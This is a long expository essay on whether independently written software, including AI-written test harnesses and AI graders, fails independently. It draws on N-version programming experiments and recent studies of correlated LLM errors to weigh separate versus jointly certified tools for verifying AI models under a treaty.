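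Rerunning reduces both errors but requires more tests, about one and a half rounds on average for these models. The tools would disagree about a model exactly on the limit in half of all rounds, so the treaty would have to cap the number of rounds. It should also require a rerun after any conflict, whoever benefits. If only the host state could ask for one, a model at 52 percent would get two chances to pass a test that it passes 21 percent of the time, raising its overall chance of passing to 38 percent. Rerunning does not correct a permanent fault, which affects every round.

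With three tools, a majority vote can overrule a single faulty one, but voting discards some of the information in their results. When all three tools work correctly, voting gives the wrong verdict 12 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for averaging their 1,200 results.

The parties could also allow a tool to report that a result is too close to call. The textbook chapter describes a similar remedy, in which a version flags any comparison that came too near a threshold and the voting program ignores that version's result. If each treaty tool gave a verdict only when its score was at least 1.96 standard errors from the limit, two faultless tools would contradict each other less than once in a thousand tests of the model at 48 percent. But each would reach no verdict in 87 percent of those tests. To have an 80 percent chance of clearing that model, a tool would need about 4,900 tasks.

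## Experiments with programs written by people

The examples so far used invented numbers for how often two programs fail together. Researchers have measured this by having many people write the same program and running every version on the same inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known of these experiments. It found that the failures of separately written versions were far from independent, and a long dispute followed.

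### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, a problem that came from an aerospace company. Each program read up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, checked 15 conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given size, and combined the results into a single yes or no.

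Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification before they began, because an earlier experiment with the same task had run into ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. The students emailed their questions, and if one exposed a flaw in the specification, every student got the answer. The students also received a function for comparing decimal numbers at limited precision, because rounding differences between correct programs had looked like failures in the earlier experiment.

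Each finished program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson generated a new set for each program, because using the same set for all of them might have removed faults that several programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and checked the results against a reference program, whose original version had gone through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs, nearly all of them intermediate results, differed from the reference. They estimated that a real system might take about 20 years to encounter a million inputs like these.

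Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 17 others were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

The number of joint failures that independence predicts follows from the published test statistic, z = 100.51. This is the observed count minus the expected count, μ, divided by the standard deviation. For rare events the standard deviation is close to √μ, so

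(1,255 − μ) ÷ √μ ≈ 100.5

and μ is about 126. The programs failed together on ten times as many inputs as they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson needed a z of only 2.33 to reject independence with 99 percent confidence.

Treaty parties would care more about the share of one harness's failures that the other repeats, and the published tables contain enough to work it out. The 27 programs produced 18,962 failures in total. Counting every pair of programs that failed on the same input gives 4,550 joint failures. Each program has 26 possible partners, and each joint failure belongs to two programs, so the average share is

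2 × 4,550 ÷ (26 × 18,962) ≈ 1.8 percent

Comparing two programs picked at random would have exposed about 98 percent of the failures of either one and missed about 2 percent. One very bad program accounts for half of all the failures, and it failed alone on most of those inputs. Without it, the share missed rises to 3 to 4 percent.

A treaty would have only one pair of harnesses, though, and the pairs in the experiment varied widely. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs also failed on all of them. Comparing those two programs might have revealed none of the Virginia program's failures.

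### The mistakes they shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and by their preliminary count about half involved more than one program. Some faults unique to one program were ordinary slips. For example, one programmer typed y[i] instead of y[j], and the program failed on 1,297 inputs. The shared faults were usually more obscure.

One shared fault arose in comparing two angles. Four programmers compared the cosines of the angles rather than the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers, because the cosines of small angles are all very close to 1. For instance, the cosines of half a degree and one degree both round to 1.000. The four programs therefore treated some different angles as equal, and each failed on between 71 and 206 inputs as a result.

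Another shared fault arose in deciding whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are on one line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case, where the first point lies between the other two. This fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those.

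Knight and Leveson attribute the first fault to a poor understanding of computer arithmetic and the second to a poor understanding of geometry, and neither to the specification. They suggest that compilers and tests may catch random slips but miss mistakes that come from common misconceptions. Reviewers of a jointly certified tool could miss those mistakes too.

Some programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated, and the launch task may be unusually prone to this. It combines many conditions with "or", so other conditions can mask a wrong value, as they did in the reactor programs. Bishop calculates that this masking alone could make joint failures ten to a hundred times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, and calls the launch task something of a worst case.

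### How much the distance between teams helped

Every shared fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart, so the faults probably did not come only from bad habits that students had learned at one university. By their tables, two programs from different universities failed together on an average of 11 of the million inputs, only about a quarter fewer than the 15 for two programs from the same university.

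Programs written by separate national teams can still share faults, even if the teams have less in common than the students at two American universities, who all wrote in Pascal. This is discouraging for the idea that national separation will make two harnesses fail differently. Teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote the reactor protection programs that Bishop describes. When the researchers ran the finished programs against each other, they found seven faults, all caused by gaps and ambiguities in the written requirements. Five appeared in only one program each, and two appeared in two programs each. The teams were experienced and worked under good quality control, so they had left no programming mistakes to share, but they had all started from the same requirements.

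### The dispute over method

Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a careless form of it. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics complained mainly that the students had no common development method. Joseph even wrote that the study "did not use NVP". Knight and Leveson replied that they had let the students choose their methods, and had followed the procedure in published papers by Avizienis and his colleagues.

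Avizienis and Lyu also objected that the programs were a one-term class project. In their own flight control experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), paid pairs of students had worked full-time for 12 weeks. Knight and Leveson answered that all of these experiments used students. In their experiment, a program by someone with more than ten years of professional experience shared failures with a program by a student who had none.

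Joseph called 200 acceptance tests far too few for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would not be enough for such software, but said they used the 200 tests only to check whether a program its author had already tested was fit for the experiment. They also cited a study in which Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to detect the faults that cause coincident failures.

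Finally, the critics said that their own results were different. In the UCLA flight control experiment, six teams wrote the same program in six languages. They removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of programs had an identical fault. Later testing found five more faults, again with one identical pair. Knight and Leveson pointed out that two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so counting identical faults does not test independence. Their reply compares five experiments:

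| | Knight and Leveson | Chen | Kelly | NASA | UCLA flight control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 7 | 18 | 20 | 6 |
| Test inputs | 1,000,000 | 32 | 100 | 921,000 | 1,000 |
| Average failure rate of one program | 0.07% | Not reported | 27% | 0.6% | Not reported |
| Average failure rate of three programs with voting | 0.004% | 10% | 20% | 0.02% | Not reported |
| Independent failures? | No | Not tested | Not tested | No | Not tested |

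Liming Chen and Kelly ran their experiments at UCLA under Avizienis. Knight and Leveson cite the failure rates as proof that their own programs were better, but this is weak evidence because the tasks and inputs differed and, as they concede, Kelly may have deliberately chosen difficult cases. The bottom row supports them much more strongly. The UCLA researchers had never tested independence, so none of their results could contradict its rejection. In Kelly's experiment, voting only reduced the failure rate from 27 to 20 percent, which also shows how little it helps when the programs are poor.

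According to the reply, the UCLA flight control specification was 64 pages long, against six for the launch task, because it told programmers which algorithms to use. The UCLA team itself concluded that part of it was too detailed and had made the programs more alike. This is a problem for a treaty, because the more scoring choices its specification settles, the less room the two teams have to make different mistakes.

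The critics were right that a stricter process helps. Lyu later ran another flight control experiment with the avionics company Rockwell, using a clearer specification and closer control of how teams received corrections. Each team asked an average of 11 questions, compared with 150 in the NASA experiment. Bishop reports that the programs had about 0.05 faults per thousand lines after two rounds of acceptance tests, against about 3 in Knight and Leveson's experiment and 1 in NASA's. Eleven of the 12 programs had no known faults left. These results make a good case for careful development, but they also mean that a second program would catch very few faults.

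### The NASA programs and a repeat in Hong Kong

NASA's experiment is the closest to a neutral test of the dispute, because Knight and Kelly, from both sides, took part. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991), Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues studied 20 programs written by two-person teams at four American universities. The programs calculated an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which could be faulty. Like Knight and Leveson, the researchers concluded that the programs did not fail independently.

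In *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, Walker and Caglayan (1991) traced the failures to eight misconceptions. Five of these occurred in more than one program, and each of those five occurred at more than one university.

The most widespread fault concerned how the program finds a bad sensor. The sensors sit on four faces of a pyramid-like block, and the program compares each pair of faces, making six comparisons. If one face has a bad sensor, the three comparisons that involve it should fail. Sometimes four failed, and five teams at three universities did not handle this case correctly. One of their programs declared that the whole system had failed, while another carried on as if every sensor were working. Anyone comparing those two outputs would have noticed the problem, but two wrong yes/no verdicts would match, so comparing them would not reveal it.

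*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports more encouraging results for the same programs at the development stage. System testing found 61 distinct faults, of which seven (less than 12 percent) were shared between programs. Some of these appeared in as many as 14 programs, but most were trivial and easy to find. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

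In 2002, 17 years after the American experiment, researchers in Hong Kong gave the same task to 34 teams of undergraduates, who wrote in C instead of Pascal and worked from a corrected specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) compared the two sets of programs in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* and found five kinds of mistake that occurred in both. For example, 11 of the 20 American teams and 4 of the 34 Hong Kong teams left out a required step that cut each sensor reading down to 12 bits.

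But the finished Hong Kong programs were much better. Thirty of them passed all 100,000 random tests. The other four produced 4,731 failures, and two programs failed together on only 57 inputs. One program was involved in all 57, and its programmers had typed in some results by hand to match particular test cases. Cai and colleagues credit the improvement to the stable specification, better training and a more controlled process.

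They also calculate that three programs with majority voting would be 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as one. That estimate is too high because it assumes that a group of three is 11 times as reliable as a pair that fails only when both programs do. But a majority of three fails whenever any two programs fail, and three programs contain three pairs, so in these data a group of three would fail about three times as often as such a pair. A direct count from the 57 joint failures still gives a large gain of about 460 times.

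### Three ordinary programs or one very good one

Knight and Leveson concluded from their experiment that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, and they advised designers of critical systems to wait for more evidence. They did not conclude that the method is useless, though people often cite the experiment as a reason to avoid it. Van der Meulen reports that in a later paper on the same 27 programs, they found three programs with majority voting to be 20 to 50 times as reliable as one.

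The money spent on several programs could instead go toward making one program better. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several ordinary programs are a better buy than a single excellent one. If voting among three programs cuts failures by a factor of 20, a developer who spends the same budget on one program has to make it 20 times as reliable as an ordinary program to match that. Hatton judged that the difference in reliability between ordinary software and the best available was smaller than the gain from voting. He also expected the advantage of several programs to grow as the required reliability rose.

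This last claim depends on an assumption that voting helps more when the individual programs are better. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) checked this assumption against two sets of data in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*. With Knight and Leveson's programs, they imitated a better development process by removing the worst programs one at a time. With NASA's, they compared results for different sensor conditions, some of which caused many more failures than others. The table gives some of their results.

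| Programs | Failures of one program per million inputs | Failures of three with voting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, all 27 | 698 | 37 | 19 times |
| Knight and Leveson, without the 4 worst | 191 | 26 | 7 times |
| Knight and Leveson, without the 15 worst | 17 | 0.2 | 92 times |
| NASA, conditions with the fewest failures | 38 | 18 | 2 times |
| NASA, conditions with the second most failures | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
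| NASA, conditions with the most failures | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times |

In Knight and Leveson's data, the gain from voting first falls and then rises as the programs improve, which broadly supports Hatton. In NASA's data, voting helps least under the conditions where single programs are most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in advance which pattern a project will follow, and they called Hatton's general claim "not trustworthy".

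The critics admit that neither set of data tests Hatton's assumption well. Removing bad programs with hindsight is different from writing better ones, and after 15 removals only 12 programs are left, half of which never failed. The NASA comparison changes the inputs but not the programmers' skill. The critique shows that the assumption is unproven, but not that one good program is the better choice.

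In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha reached the opposite conclusion from Hatton. According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Sha found that when a project has limited time and money, one program is almost always better than three with voting. Each of the three gets only part of the effort, so each is likely to be worse than the single program would have been. Two large states could easily pay for a harness each, so money may matter less to them than it did in Sha's analysis. But people who know how to test advanced AI models are harder to find, and a joint project could put the best of them from both states on one program.

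The experiments suggest a rough target for joint review of a single tool. If two separate harnesses shared failures as rarely as an average pair of Knight and Leveson's programs, and engineers settled every disagreement correctly, joint review would have to remove the faults behind about 98 percent of the single tool's failures to do as well. It would be unlikely to achieve that. An experiment with professional programmers suggests a lower target. Littlewood and colleagues report in their 2001 review that adding a second program masked only about 70 percent of the first one's failures. The second program was a backup that took over when a check detected an error, so some of the remaining failures may have come from the check.

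Littlewood and colleagues also note that some groups of three programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. The parties would not know whether their own tools formed such a group. All 27 programs had passed their acceptance tests, and most of the students who estimated their own program's reliability guessed too low.

A second program can also help testers find faults before anyone relies on either one. They run both programs on the same inputs and investigate every difference, so they don't have to work out the right answers first. Bishop reports that researchers who repeated the testing of the reactor protection programs this way found 31 of 33 known faults, and also found one that had gone undetected because the original acceptance test was wrong. On the launch programs the method found 18 of 27 faults, as many as more laborious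 methods did, even though the researchers counted a fault only if a majority of the programs outvoted the faulty one. Treaty parties that wanted to certify a single harness could still have a separate team write a second one and use it only to look for mistakes in the first.

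## Experiments with programs written and graded by AI

Two states that built separate harnesses today would probably have AI write much of the code and might also use AI models to grade written answers. Researchers have measured how often AI-written programs make the same mistakes as each other, and how often AI graders do.

### The 1986 experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's missile-launch task to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs. They used five agent products with 23 models, most of them American and some from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model tried to write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 attempts. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 never produced the required program, five crashed at once and four gave wrong answers.

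On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed and the worst failed 10,469 times. The programs averaged 387 failures, while the students' programs in 1986 averaged 698. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

The AI programs shared far more of their failures than the students' programs did, even though the count of 429 is only 3.7 times the prediction, against ten times for the students. That count treats an input on which 18 programs fail the same as one on which two fail. Ron and colleagues' totals fit together exactly if 18 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs and 16 of them failed on no others. A second program would then fail, on average, on about 15 percent of the inputs on which the first failed, compared with about 2 percent for the students. Without the worst program in each experiment,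 the figures are about 30 percent and 3 to 4 percent.

Most of the failures came from two of the 15 launch conditions. Both involve checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many of the AI programs instead used the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle over 90 degrees, but in a long, flat triangle the circumcircle is much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle will wrongly report that the points don't fit.

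This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. OpenAI's Codex was the only agent whose admitted programs never failed.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explains a smaller group of failures, in which programs measured an angle in two ways that are equal in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. But the circle conditions look difficult rather than ambiguous, and the mistake resembles the students' geometry errors. A treaty specification could warn programmers about a mistake like this only after someone had found it.

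### What two parties would have seen

Suppose two states each pick one of the 48 programs at random and compare the results on all million inputs. There are 1,128 possible pairs.

| The two programs | Pairs | Failures that a comparison exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Both flawless | 351 (31%) | None to find |
| One flawless, one faulty | 567 (50%) | All |
| Both faulty, failing on exactly the same inputs | 121 (11%) | Few or none |
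| Both faulty, failing on different inputs at least some of the time | 89 (8%) | Some or all |

In half the pairs, the comparison catches every error, because one program is always right. Of the pairs in which both programs have faults, 58 percent fail on exactly the same inputs. Using different agents reduces that share only from 65 to 55 percent, and using different languages only from 63 to 55 percent.

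The states would not know which row of the table applied to them. If programs that fail on the same inputs also give the same wrong outputs, 472 pairs would agree on every input, but in 121 of those pairs, about a quarter, both programs would be wrong on some inputs. Perfect agreement over a million inputs would therefore be much weaker evidence of correctness than it sounds.

Ron and colleagues also tested majority voting in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But 10,296 of those groups contain at least two flawless programs, which outvote the third if it fails. Of the other 7,000 groups, only 1,548 (22 percent) never failed. Voting does protect a state that cannot tell which programs are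 flawless, but in this experiment most of the protection came from the quality of the programs rather than their diversity.

### More models, more problems

The launch task is a single, unusual problem, and the models may have seen solutions to it during training. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, with three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination come to about 200,000 programs.

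The researchers left out problems that were too easy or too hard, then discarded the 41 percent of programs that failed any of three basic tests. Among the remaining faulty programs, about two-thirds of pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. The share rose to 72 percent for edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. A harness is also most likely to go wrong on edge cases, such as awkward records, so a second harness might be least helpful to the parties on the records where they most need it.

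Nogueira and colleagues then measured how often a majority vote among programs passed every test for a problem. The rate rose from 88 percent for one program to 90 percent for three and 91 percent for five. These gains were 43 and 44 percent as large as they would have been if the programs had failed independently. The next table shows how the gain depended on what the programs had in common.

| What the programs shared or varied | Three programs, shared | Three programs, varied | Five programs, shared | Five programs, varied |
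|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| Language | 37% | 44% | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% | 42% | 44% |

The choice of model matters most. Two states that used the same popular coding model would lose much of the benefit of separate tools, even if their engineers wrote different prompts and chose different languages. Some combinations of models were much better than others. Groups of five programs from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 69 percent of the possible gain, while one combination of two weak models did worse with voting than without it.

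No combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair passed every test 97 percent of the time, and GPT-OSS alone did so 98 percent of the time. This favours a joint tool if the parties can agree on the best model to write it. But a state might reasonably refuse to rely on code from its rival's model, and two somewhat weaker programs could then be the only acceptable choice.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged on it. Two harnesses that shared a fault like this would sometimes disagree, which would at least alert the parties. But if engineers then corrected only the disputed record, both harnesses could still be wrong on many others.

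Both experiments used short, self-contained tasks, and neither used the strongest models now available. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, so a pair of harnesses would be more likely to include a flawless one. It is much harder to predict whether the remaining mistakes would overlap less. In Nogueira and colleagues' data, stronger models had more distinctive failures, but studies of models answering questions have found the opposite.

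### Graders that share mistakes

A harness can check whether a model found a password without using an AI grader, but it may need one to judge a page of advice on growing a dangerous virus. Government institutes have used AI graders in joint tests.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guesses. In a second set, with 349 models and usually ten choices per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

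Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models without an answer key. Graders scored models weaker than themselves too high because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They scored stronger models too low because they rejected correct answers that differed from their own wrong ones. Under a treaty, scores that are too low would help a host state whose model is more capable than the grader. An answer key written by experts should remove much of the problem if the key is correct. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), one science question has B as its official answer, but every model chose D.

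Graders also give higher scores to models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found this with all nine graders they tested, even after controlling for the graded models' accuracy. For instance, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family gave a small Qwen model 71 percent and a Llama model from the American company Meta 67 percent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the small Qwen model 41 percent.

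*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar bias in rankings of medical answers. Each of eight graders ranked its own model's answers higher than the other graders did, by 1.22 places on average. In a treaty test, this bias would raise the score and could put a model over the limit. The host state would therefore argue for a foreign grader and the inspecting state for the host's own, so the treaty would have to name the graders in advance.

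*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a serious objection to the evidence on shared errors. The researchers reanalysed the same two sets of answers and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some of it became slightly negative. Models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model gets wrong because of shared training looks the same as a hard one. They concluded that the data could not distinguish the two explanations.

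The cause of a shared error matters less to treaty parties than to these researchers, because comparing results misses the error whatever its cause. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, hard inputs alone are enough to make programs fail together. The cause would matter when the parties looked for a remedy, since a grader with different training might avoid a shared misconception but would still struggle with a hard question.

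### How much a second grader adds

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading American models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each had to pick the better of two answers, and the researchers compared its choice with a trusted label. On average the models were right 92 percent of the time, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means identical errors. For two graders with the same error rate p and correlation ρ, the share of one grader's errors that the other repeats is

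p + ρ(1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60

Comparing two of these graders would therefore miss about 60 percent of the first one's errors. On a set of answers about safety, the graders were right only 71 percent of the time and the correlation was 0.60, so a comparison would miss about 72 percent of the errors. These figures are much worse than those for AI-written programs, but some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements about which of two answers is better.

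Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between the errors of leading models and those of small open models, with a correlation of only 0.07. A small model would still not be a good check on a leading model's grading, because it was wrong on about a third of the pairs. By these figures, it would repeat about 43 percent of the leading model's errors and dispute about a third of its correct verdicts. The parties would then have to separate the mistaken disputes from the useful ones.

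Two graders can share many errors and still disagree often. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found high disagreement among graders judging the same output. The team included staff of Canada's National Research Council and Singapore's media and technology regulator. The graders were fairly reliable on obvious harms such as violence but unreliable on financial advice, and the language and style of the text also affected their verdicts. With separate national tools, people from both states might have to settle many disagreements, and they would still miss the cases in which both graders made the same error.

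### Do American and Chinese models make different mistakes?

The best direct evidence on graders comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The nine graders included GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini from American companies, Qwen and DeepSeek from Chinese ones, and Mistral from a French one. They decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people.

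Together, the nine graders provided as much information as about 2.2 independent graders, and a pair provided as much as about 1.45 on average. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. Many of the items were ambiguous even to people, but Kohli estimates that groups of human judges provided about twice as much independent information.

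Graders from the same company made only slightly more similar errors than graders from different companies, with average error correlations of about 0.44 and 0.39. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies: Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek.

Evidence from other tasks also gives little reason to expect models to divide cleanly by country. Nogueira and colleagues report that the two models whose programs had the most closely related failures were Claude 3 Haiku, which is American, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which is Chinese. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), four models divided up social budgets for Spain and Germany. Claude and DeepSeek made the most similar choices, with a correlation of 0.99 for Spain, and GPT-4o differed most from the others. Budget choices have no right answer, so this result shows similar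 preferences rather than shared errors.

American and Chinese models did make different kinds of mistakes with Chinese internet slang. *CIBuzzBench* (2026) asked models to choose the English equivalent of a Chinese expression. The leading American models' most common mistake was to pick a phrase used in similar situations but with a different meaning. Literal translations made up a larger share of DeepSeek's and Qwen's mistakes. Differences between countries' models may therefore help when the models grade Chinese text or text that depends on cultural knowledge. They seem less likely to help with computer code or scientific reasoning, which would probably make up most of a treaty test.

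A pairing of American and Chinese graders could still be useful. Correlations within Kohli's pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so some pairs were much more informative than others. The parties would have to measure the overlap instead of assuming it was small because the models came from different countries.

### What cheap versions are good for

The old objection to N-version programming was its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post on the new experiment, notes that N independent versions used to cost about N times as much as one. Coding agents have made them much cheaper to write, so two states could now order 50 versions of a harness where they might once have struggled to pay for three.

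Checking those versions still takes a lot of work, because the host state has to examine every program that will run beside its model and experts have to investigate disagreements. Programs that only score saved records take less work to check because they never need access to the model's weights.

Cheap AI-written versions may be more useful for finding mistakes before the test than for voting during it. The difficulty function θ, the proportion of possible programs that fail on a given input, was once too expensive to estimate. With many AI-written versions, the parties can roughly estimate it for the kinds of programs that current models write. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the estimate was about 0.375 (18 of 48 versions) on the 419 shared inputs.

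A group of versions flags those inputs if at least one program in it fails on them and at least one does not. The chance of this is 48 percent for two programs picked at random from the 48, 72 percent for three and more than 99 percent for ten. Engineers could then investigate the disagreement, find the circle mistake, add a warning to the specification and correct every version.

This method would work for both separate national tools and a single certified one, but it would miss any mistake that every version makes.

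## Independent programs in everyday use

Aircraft makers, railways, oil companies and the operators of a cryptocurrency have for years run separately written programs on the same jobs. Their experience shows what people do when two programs in real use disagree, which the controlled experiments did not cover.

### Systems that stop when two programs disagree

On the Airbus A310, an airliner that entered service in 1983, two programs control the slats and flaps, the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing. The programs run on different microprocessors, and the system compares their outputs continuously. According to Knight and Leveson, if the outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the system disconnects after a fixed delay, and the crew can fly on and land using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg.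 If the programs gave different results, the signals turned red.

Bishop notes that comparison is easy in railway signalling because the data are simple on/off values. An aircraft's flap position can take any value within a range, so Airbus needed a threshold for comparison. A test harness produces both kinds of output. Its result on one task is like a signal, so any difference between two harnesses is worth investigating. Its final score is more like a flap position, so comparing scores requires a tolerance.

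Both systems have a safe state, and in each, one organisation owns both programs and pays for the false alarms. The closest equivalent to a red signal in a treaty would be a hold on the model's release. The host state would keep the model off the market while the two tools disagreed, and engineers from both sides would have, say, 30 days to find the cause. The inspecting state could still gain from false alarms, because each one would delay a rival's product. The treaty would also need a rule for what happens when the time runs out.

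A hold also works only before release. Once a model has millions of users, stopping it could itself be dangerous. And a hold has no effect on a model that a state uses only in its own laboratories or armed forces.

Later Airbus airliners partly solve the problem of stopping in mid-air by using pairs of computers. In each pair, one computer monitors the other with different software. If the two disagree by more than a set amount, that pair shuts down and another pair, with a different mix of software, takes over. Two states could copy this by keeping a second pair of harnesses in reserve, but the host state would then have to examine four programs instead of two.

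Aviation regulators give little automatic credit for having two programs. Littlewood and colleagues report that using different software in the Airbus A320, A330 and A340 added to confidence in the aircraft, but that their safety approval did not rely on it. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) cites one reason from the main aviation software standard, which is that developers usually cannot measure how different two programs are. Treaty parties that checked each harness less carefully because there were two would depart from this practice.

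### What Boeing kept common on the 777

The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, was Boeing's first airliner to use computers rather than cables to link the pilot to the main control surfaces. Three primary flight computers calculate how those surfaces should move. Boeing originally wanted a different program in each. The planned languages were C, Ada and PLM, according to *Boeing 777* (Pilgrim, 2002), an online post by an engineer at the company that built the computers.

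According to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995), three teams began work on separate versions, but they kept asking Boeing to clarify its specification, and progress was slow. Boeing eventually had one team write a single program for all three computers. Littlewood and colleagues give a related reason. Keeping the versions separate would have meant restricting contact between the software engineers and the engineers who designed the aircraft's systems, and that contact is an important defence against mistaken requirements.

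Such contact might prevent mistakes like one found in early test flights. The program compared the rudder's reported position with its commanded position, and shut down rudder control if they differed too much. On several flights the reported movement was about 2 degrees more than the commanded movement, and the pilots lost rudder control. The programmers had not realised how much the tail would bend. Three teams working from the same information could easily have made the same mistake, but someone who knew the structure of the tail might have noticed it.

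Boeing used different processors in the 777's flight computers. In *Boeing B-777*, Bartley (2001) explains that each computer contains three "lanes" that do the same calculations, and that two lanes can rule out a third if its output is wrong. The three computers then compare their commands and send out the middle value. Bartley calls the lanes identical, but this probably refers to their calculations, because Littlewood and colleagues say that the processors differ and Pilgrim says that the Ada program runs on three different targets. A design fault in one type of chip should therefore affect only some of the lanes, but a mistake in the program can affect all nine.

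If the program shared by a plane's flight computers contains a mistake, pilots can change to a much simpler system by switching off the computers. Their controls then send signals directly to mostly analogue units that move the plane's control surfaces. Treaty parties could build something similar around a single certified testing program. Each side would run the program on its own computers, with different chips, and experts would also read a random sample of the records by hand. If a fault affected 5 percent of records, a sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected record. The experts might still make the same mistake as the program, but they would not depend on its code.

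Even running identical copies of a program on two machines can prevent many failures. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely linked machines and survived 82 percent of the failures that software caused. Many of those failures occurred only in a particular state of the operating system and the other programs, and the two machines were rarely in the same state. A harness that starts hundreds of practice computers could have many failures of this type, such as a task that times out because a machine is busy. But identical copies would not help if the scoring rule fails to detect a password, because the same error would occur on every machine.

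The 777 project also shows how deadlines can weaken a comparison. One supplier told The Seattle Times that, as bugs appeared, managers wanted suppliers to "expand the acceptable criteria" instead of fixing the problem. Two governments in a hurry to announce a result could likewise widen the permitted gap between their tools instead of fixing a fault. Widening the limits is sometimes right, and it was how the engineers solved the rudder problem, but the governments should do it only for a technical reason that both sides' engineers accept.

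### Nine programs for the same seismic data

Oil and gas companies look for deposits by sending sound into the ground and recording the echoes. The recordings are very noisy, so software has to process them in dozens of steps before geologists can use them. By the early 1990s, competing companies had written their own packages in secret, often from the same published mathematics. Les Hatton and Andy Roberts ran the same data through nine of these packages.

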